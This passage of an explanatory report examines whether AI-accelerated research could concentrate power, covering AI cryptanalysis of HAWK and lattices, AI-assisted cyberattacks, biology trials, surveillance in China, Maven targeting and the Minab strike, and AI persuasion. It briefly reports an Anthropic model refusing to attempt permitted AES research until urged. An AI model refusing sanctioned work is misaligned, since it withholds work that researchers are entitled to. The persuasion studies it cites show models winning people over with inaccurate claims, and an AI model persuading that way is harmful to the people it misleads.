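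In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that slow adoption would only delay the transformation. He argues that AI that could do any job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like the car, because a business could give it work without first redesigning everything. He also notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that would not make the essay wrong.

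Slow adoption across society protects less against misuse than against rapid economic change. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt them, as Anthropic already does. A military laboratory could move quickly too. If everyone else adopts AI slowly, the early users' advantage could grow. Unreliable AI would hold back the early users as well, so that part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies.

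### The industrial explosion

The surest way past the physical limit is to build much more equipment. This could happen through an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Factories today need human workers, which they can't produce. If AI could control robots well enough to replace those workers, factories could produce the robots, which would build more factories and power stations, and the growth would compound.

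Binder, who works for Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced human labour. He used American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the machinery and buildings they hold. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could make more of everything it uses. Its output could double about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

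| Version of the automated economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 American production methods | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| The same, with half of output going to consumption | 20 months |
| The same, without fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods adapted to machines | 4 to 8 months |

The last estimate comes from Binder's follow-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a wider range, from a few years down to a few months. They think peak growth could be even faster, because some living things copy themselves within days.

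If research equipment doubled every year along with everything else, the elevenfold increase needed for a tenfold speed-up at a ρ of −1 would take about three and a half years. But doubling could not start at that rate, because the economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

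The time it takes to scale up robot production could slow the acceleration. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, was doubling only every eight years. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. The tightest constraint on parts is the supply of precision gears for robot joints, which would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if all the gears went to them.

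Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them surges. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Either would be a huge increase, but still small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. The estimates leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would matter more after the first few waves of production.

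Computer chips may be another constraint. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be the hardest part, but doubted this would prevent rapid growth. Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. Binder also considers a scenario in which one task in twenty still needs a person. Workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people.

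His calculation is more convincing about how fast an automated economy would grow than about whether anyone will soon have one. It assumes AI that can do all the work, including skilled physical work, in which case growth needs no new science. Such an industrial explosion could supply the laboratories that research lacks, and better research could improve the robots. But the physical limit on research would remain for at least the first few years, when AI could already be transforming fields that need little equipment.

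### Which fields would speed up first

How much AI speeds up a field depends mostly on how researchers test their ideas. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, observes that nearly every stage of software development happens on a computer, so AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times without a physical experiment. A computer can also check mathematical proofs. Software and mathematics would therefore probably speed up before the development of drugs and chips, which requires physical tests.

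Fields also differ in how much useful data they have for AI. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast data-rich biology with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are scarce. They find that AI helps more with designing things than with choosing questions. Some stages of research in a field can therefore speed up more than others. For example, AI might produce promising drugs much faster than hospitals could test them, leaving a growing queue for trials.

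Factories and medicine would follow later, as robots multiplied and trials finished. Some actors would face shorter delays than others. Part of the wait in medicine comes from rules that protect patients, which a government developing a weapon might ignore. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that a state that disregards environmental regulation might build industry faster than its rivals.

Bottlenecks also do less to prevent harm than to prevent rapid growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because improving an economy means strengthening nearly all of its links, while an attacker has to break only one. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. That could happen well before AI had done much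 for medicine or manufacturing.

Institutions would probably change last. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help officials think faster, but a legislature would still have to debate and vote. New tools for hacking or surveillance could therefore come into use years before the laws meant to control them.

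## What AI-driven research has produced so far

By December 2026, AI had produced major results in mathematics and in cryptography, the study of codes that keep information private and prove its origin. Computers can check much of the work in both fields, and Oettl expected research to speed up first in such fields. There are no comparable public results in physical technology. Armed forces use AI to help choose targets, but nobody has publicly shown a new weapon or industry that AI invented. Secret programmes may have gone further.

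AI settled several famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a computer-checked version followed a day later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, after working on it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. These results have not yet led to a new technology. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, some experts doubt that the new mathematics offers a practical way to break RSA, a code that protects much of online banking. To break it, an attacker would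 need a fast way to split a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it.

### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography is the best test of the argument so far, because a discovery in it can affect security immediately. Someone who breaks a widely used code can read other people's messages or forge their signatures without first building a laboratory or a factory.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand quantum computers, experimental machines that could in theory break most signature schemes in use today. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for civilian cryptography, was considering HAWK as a standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

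Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced Anthropic model, then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage charges. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several copies of the model worked together, and after one dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work. The researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised them on managing the project.

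The Hacker News (2026) gave Anthropic's estimates of the work an attacker would need:

| Version of HAWK | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million-fold |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion-fold |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^106-fold |

The smallest version became weak enough for Anthropic to demonstrate the attack in full, while the two larger ones remained impractical to attack. Anthropic calls this halving the key strength, because HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of its keys to restore the security they had promised. Larger keys would have removed much of HAWK's advantage over its competitors, and the designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. The newsletter pointed out that they had received the attack in June and had had weeks to check it.

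Comparing 60 hours of AI work with two years of human review doesn't give a reliable measure of speed-up, because the reviewers also had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do during those two years. The $100,000 is the cost of a successful attack on HAWK, and estimating the average cost of a discovery would require knowing how many other codes Anthropic's models tried and failed to break. People have also found fatal flaws late in the process, including one that made it possible to break SIKE, an earlier candidate, in an hour on a laptop.

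Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for attacks on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 encrypts a message in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. The model found an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still completely impractical. It had at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and a researcher had to keep urging it to look for new ideas.

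The discovery took about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence that it was correct. Even if the AI had found it instantly, the project would have finished only about a fifth sooner. By contrast, Anthropic could check the HAWK attack quickly by running it. It did the same with a later attack that recovers a key for a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The human part of the work therefore shrinks much more when a computer can test the answer than when people have to follow the reasoning themselves.

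### The lattice papers

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the standards that NIST has adopted to resist attacks by quantum computers rely on hard lattice problems: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than any previously known method, but only for very large lattices.

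The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, assessed the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why a striking theoretical result has no practical effect yet. The new algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and c is a constant. Older attacks take exponential time, so doubling n roughly doubles the exponent. With the new algorithm, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by only about 27 percent. The codes would therefore gain much less security from a larger n than cryptographers had believed.

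ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more parts. At the sizes people use, the new attack is far slower than the old ones. Against the weakest version of either standard, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

CIRG thought it reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon, but did not know whether it would ever threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older codes they replace. It also recommended standardising more codes that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. NIST (2026) also assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the attack would need resources "far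 beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

Three of the papers also helped defenders by strengthening the case for codes that use unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give an attacker less to exploit. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The attack on HAWK helped defenders too, because it exposed a weak design before anyone depended on it.

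### Discoveries that remain secret

Two days later, US officials revealed that AI companies had told the government about discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The joint statement came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to them. On the same day, however, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant codes.

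The NSA also called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat, which seems to contradict the joint statement. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues that the agencies were answering different questions. Nobody can break most encrypted traffic today, but spies can store it to decrypt later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing it. Encryption that will be broken in ten years is therefore already too weak for a message that must stay secret for 20.

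Outsiders have had to guess which codes are at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects their clues and separates them from the published work on lattices. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Many of the codes that protect web traffic are based on elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, one such curve, though cryptographers may call a code broken long before anyone can use the break to read messages. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

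Google and Mozilla still announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, which attributes the secret discoveries to both OpenAI and Anthropic. That makes Valsorda's guess more plausible but does not confirm it. Rumours that AI had broken RSA at its usual key length of 2,048 bits appear to be false. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored with AI's help had 896 bits, and factoring it took an Anthropic engineer about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

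Replacing codes takes years because they are built into many separate programs and devices. Under rules from June 2026, American government agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace those systems' signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Most other systems have until 2035. After the December warnings, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old codes but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Anyone who learned of a serious weakness in 2026 and kept it secret could therefore have years to use it.

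### Who knew, and when

Researchers who find a security flaw usually warn the people responsible for the system before they tell the public. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies of its paper to the US government and industry partners, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list on July 28, the day it published the paper. In the lattice case, it sent its findings to several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, and also gave drafts to the government.

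During those two weeks, on November 29, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing, posted the title of the main paper in scrambled form. Others had unscrambled it by the next morning, and rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price meanwhile rose 15 percent.

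Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why the company had left it to people like him to reassure the public. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long. The delay did let the reviewers publish a careful assessment on the same evening as the papers. But a delay is easier to defend for a dangerous discovery than for one the company already believed had no practical effect.

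These events show the first three links in the argument on a small scale. AI sped up research, the research produced knowledge that matters for security, and a few organisations had that knowledge before everyone else. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, parts of the US government and some companies they had briefed knew more about which codes were weak than the billions of people who rely on them. Even members of Congress had to ask for a classified briefing. The companies also decided much of what happened next. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told its researchers to stop using AI to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

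Unequal access to these discoveries did not lead to control over people. There is no public evidence that anyone used them to spy on or attack anybody, and the companies told the government about them. If both OpenAI and Anthropic made such discoveries, neither could count on being the only one to know. A government has stronger reasons to keep them secret than a company that sells software to the public, because its intelligence agencies benefit from reading foreign messages. Soghoian suggests that the NSA may have already known about these weaknesses and been exploiting them, but has no evidence that it did.

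Secrecy also fails if someone steals the secret, and AI companies have suffered break-ins. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the three agencies expect that even without theft, criminals and hostile states will use such AI too, and they want to strengthen American systems before that happens.

### Software flaws and cyberattacks

Most attackers look for mistakes in the software around encryption instead of breaking the encryption itself, and AI has become very good at finding those mistakes. At its launch, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws without human help in almost every program the company tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. Anthropic restricted who could use it. Defenders can also benefit when a flaw is found, if they can repair it, but they are struggling to keep up with the number of flaws that AI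 finds.

On November 24, 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models or with illegally resold access to better ones. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic says it has found theoretical weaknesses in encryption technology*. He also told Parliament that attackers had probably used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. The department took state pension and disability benefit portals offline as a precaution, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

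In a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to, insure against or defend against attacks, some also reported 30 to 100 percent more breaches in October than in earlier periods, according to UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards*. These figures are rough because the firms compared October with different periods, and victims may have become more likely to suspect AI.

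The National Cyber Security Centre also found that the attacks were of familiar kinds. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. They are therefore stronger evidence that AI spreads existing skills to more people than that it creates new weapons. This fits Amodei's fear of destruction by small groups more closely than the fear that one group will dominate, because many of the attackers used models far behind the best.

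### Biology

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used Evo, a family of AI models that learn from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to build the viruses to find out which designs worked. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers based the designs on a well-known virus with a very small genome, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people out of its training data.

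A success rate of about one in 19 is impressive for whole genomes, and it might improve. The experiment supports the claim that AI can contribute to biological invention, but it does not measure how much faster biology as a whole is advancing, and it is far from showing the tenfold speed-up that Amodei predicted.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI gives untrained people laboratory skills that they could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025 with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance.

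So few people finished that this comparison could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but those models are now more than a year old. The trial also provides little evidence of how much AI helps a trained team in a state laboratory, which matters more to the argument about domination.

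### AI research itself

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

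A long time horizon does not translate directly into faster research. A model that completes a 27-hour task half the time saves a great deal of work if a quick test can identify the failures. Much of that saving disappears if a researcher has to spend days studying each answer, as Anthropic's staff did with AES. METR finds that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, though progress on these is the hardest to measure. Such tasks include much of what a senior researcher does, such as deciding which ideas are worth a large experiment.

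The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate AI's overall effect on research at one laboratory. It concluded that AI is already speeding up that research, and gave this as its main reason for shortening its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. The estimate is more relevant to the argument than a test score because it concerns the pace of real research, but it is not a controlled comparison.

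Researchers' own impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Models have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a reason to be careful with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

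## Which technologies give power over people

Knowing that a code is weak can expose secrets, but it does not make anyone obey. If AI speeds up research as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, it will lead to many other inventions, which will be useful for different aims. A deadlier virus, for example, would help someone who wants to kill strangers but do little for someone who wants to govern them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought paper lists highly destructive technologies separately from ways of concentrating power, such as an army of machines that obeys one person.

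Three questions help to sort technologies more finely:

- Does it destroy or control? Controlling people means getting them to do some things and not others, so they have to stay alive and the ruler has to be able to tell them apart.
- How many people have to cooperate to use it? Every helper is someone who might refuse an order or warn others.
- Does it need large factories or computing centres? If it does, few organisations can have it, though outsiders may also find it easier to notice, regulate or attack.

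A would-be ruler gains most from a technology that controls people, needs few helpers and is too expensive for opponents to copy. A terrorist also wants one that needs few helpers, but it should be destructive and cheap. The answers below are rough, and those about technologies that don't exist yet are guesses.

| Technology | Destroys or controls? | People who must cooperate | Large factories or computing centres? | Who gains most |
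|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance | Controls | Many, but fewer than before | Yes | Governments |
| AI that helps choose military targets | Destroys | Many | Yes | Strong armed forces |
| Fully autonomous drones | Both | Perhaps very few | Yes, for large swarms | Whoever commands the swarm |
| AI persuasion | Controls, weakly | Few | Not to run a persuasive model | Whoever already has an audience |
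| AI strategic planning | Neither by itself | Few to get advice, many to act on it | Probably, for the best models | People who already have forces to direct |
| Engineered pathogens | Destroy | Few | No | Terrorists and blackmailers |
| Nuclear weapons | Destroy | Many | Yes | Existing states |
| Molecular manufacturing | Could do either | Unknown | Perhaps only at first | Whoever has it first |

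### Surveillance

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a government's hold on its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how local police there bought facial-recognition technology and what happened afterwards. They collected news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of these contracts were between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

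Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a region below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. This gave a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

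It is harder to find out whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where police had more of the technology. In prefectures where police had one standard deviation more, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller, with a margin of error from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Where police had built up both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and AI bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no detectable difference, so the police technology itself was probably responsible.

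The purchases also led police departments to hire fewer officers a year later, with more of the recruits working at desks instead of on patrol. Within two years of its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, an AI firm had produced about ten more software products, a rise of 49 percent. These included products for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression can therefore help pay for better AI, which makes further repression easier. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

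Their data end in 2020, when police software could recognise a face but could not make much sense of a conversation. Amodei notes that China has already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He thinks future systems could probably break into any computer, read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.

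A list like that would contain many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million adults are organising against the government, and an AI system identifies 99 percent of them but wrongly accuses 1 percent of everyone else. It would list about a million people, and only one in a hundred of them would be organisers. A dictator might not mind punishing innocent people, but someone would still have to question, watch or arrest a million of them. Surveillance reduces the staff a government needs to find its opponents much more than the staff it needs to deal with them, unless machines do that too.

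Governments can also buy this technology from abroad. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals among the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms they studied. They started from a 2019 list of sources on AI surveillance sales that covers 75 countries and includes sellers from outside China. A German company supplied security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China, and an Israeli one helped Brazil's police seize drug smugglers' money. Amodei, whose main concern is China, thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. But the number of sales does not show that the technology works as well for the buyers, who also need cameras, records of their citizens' faces and a police force able to act on what the software finds. China already had all of these.

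### Drones and the Maven system

Drones that choose and attack targets by themselves could be used both to destroy enemies and to control people. Amodei imagines AI coordinating millions or billions of them to defeat any army in the world and then follow every citizen around. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, and that building a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one. No such swarm is publicly known to exist. In January 2026, Amodei described the drone warfare in Ukraine as not yet fully autonomous.

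A drone army, if someone built one, would have most of the features a ruler wants. Producing it would take large factories, which would keep it from most opponents, but commanding it might take only a few people. Amodei's main fear about such weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed, so a handful of people could use a drone army without persuading any soldiers to take part.

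Armed forces already use AI on a large scale for an earlier step, deciding what to attack. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data sources to help US commanders plan operations and choose targets. American forces relied on it when they attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

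One of the targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American intelligence still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although satellite images had for years shown a football pitch, play markings and walls separating the site from the base. An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

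Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke anonymously, blamed a rushed plan, outdated information and overreliance on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. The Defense Department had cut its teams for preventing civilian deaths by about 90 percent, and the team at the command that ran the attack had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams checked the school, though it is unclear whether a check would have saved it.

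Much of this remains in dispute. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings and that the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. In July, President Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data the military puts into Maven, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans made the final decisions. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* finds no evidence in public reporting that AI chose the school on its own. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* thought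 the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

According to the officials, Maven sped up the work without removing people from it. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all take part in such a strike, and any of them can object. But people are less likely to notice a reason to object when they have minutes instead of hours and trust the software to catch mistakes, so keeping humans in the process is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Better software might restore some of the protection. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

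Maven is also a tool for destroying things, and governing a population takes much finer judgement. Its users mistook a school for a naval base at Minab, so they are not ready to pick out dissidents in a city.

### Persuasion

AI that changes people's minds would give a ruler control without violence. In the largest experiments so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes. People who had a persuasive conversation moved about 9 points further towards the AI's position than people who did not. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points,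 and those who initially disagreed by 26.

A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. If the average 9-point shift faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk to 3 or 4 points.

The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30 percent of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The errors may be a by-product of producing so many claims, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Giving the models personal information about the participant helped little, adding less than half a point on average.

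Persuasion also needs less equipment than surveillance or drone swarms. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and used a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They predicted that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A government with the largest computing centres would therefore have some advantage over its opponents, but probably not an overwhelming one.

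AI now persuades better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers. Debaters who practised against the AI and studied what it would have said narrowed the gap only slightly. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can say rather than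 from unusual insight into people.

What people do matters more to a ruler than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the instructions to the AI that changed opinions most were the least effective at getting signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. Such an AI would help a party mobilise its supporters more than it would help a dictator win over enemies. Signing a petition is also far easier than informing on a neighbour or fighting in a war, so the results may not extend to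 acts like these.

Election experiments have found smaller and less consistent effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.5, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

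These results suggest that AI would be useful for propaganda, but they fall far short of Amodei's prediction. He thinks a much more powerful AI companion could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most, over months or years. The experiments tested conversations lasting minutes with paid participants. Both the opinion and petition researchers think the main obstacle outside a study may be getting people to engage at all.

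A government or company that runs a popular chatbot can reach people more easily, because hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week. It could slip political arguments into conversations that users started for other reasons. Its rivals could do the same with their own chatbots, and the opposing arguments might largely cancel out. Persuasion would therefore give the most power to someone who could also suppress other voices, which censors have long done without AI.

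### Strategic planning

Amodei also worries about AI that advises on strategy, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the statesman who unified Germany. It could plan diplomacy, research and war, and work out how best to combine drones, surveillance and propaganda. Although only a few people would need to see its advice, many people or machines would have to carry it out, so it would add most to the power of someone who already has an army, a police force or a large company.

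His case rests on how capable he expects AI to become in general, not on tests of its political judgement. Such tests are hard to design. While a program can be checked in seconds, it may take years to see whether an alliance was wise, and no one finds out what would have happened without it. War games produce results sooner, but they simplify much of what makes politics hard, such as uncertainty about what a rival wants. Real opponents would also adapt, perhaps with AI advisers of their own.

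The use of Maven in Iran is weak evidence about this ability. Officials had already decided to paralyse Iran's armed forces before Iran could respond, and the software helped them fill in the list of targets. Choosing that aim, or judging whether the war was a good idea, is a different task. Better advice could matter a great deal in a close contest, but nobody can yet say how much AI would add to what experienced generals and diplomats already know.

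### Weapons of mass destruction

Weapons that kill on a huge scale are much less useful for ruling people. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen cannot choose whom it infects, so it may spread to their own supporters. It also kills the people a ruler needs to grow food and pay taxes. These drawbacks don't matter to a terrorist who only wants to destroy.

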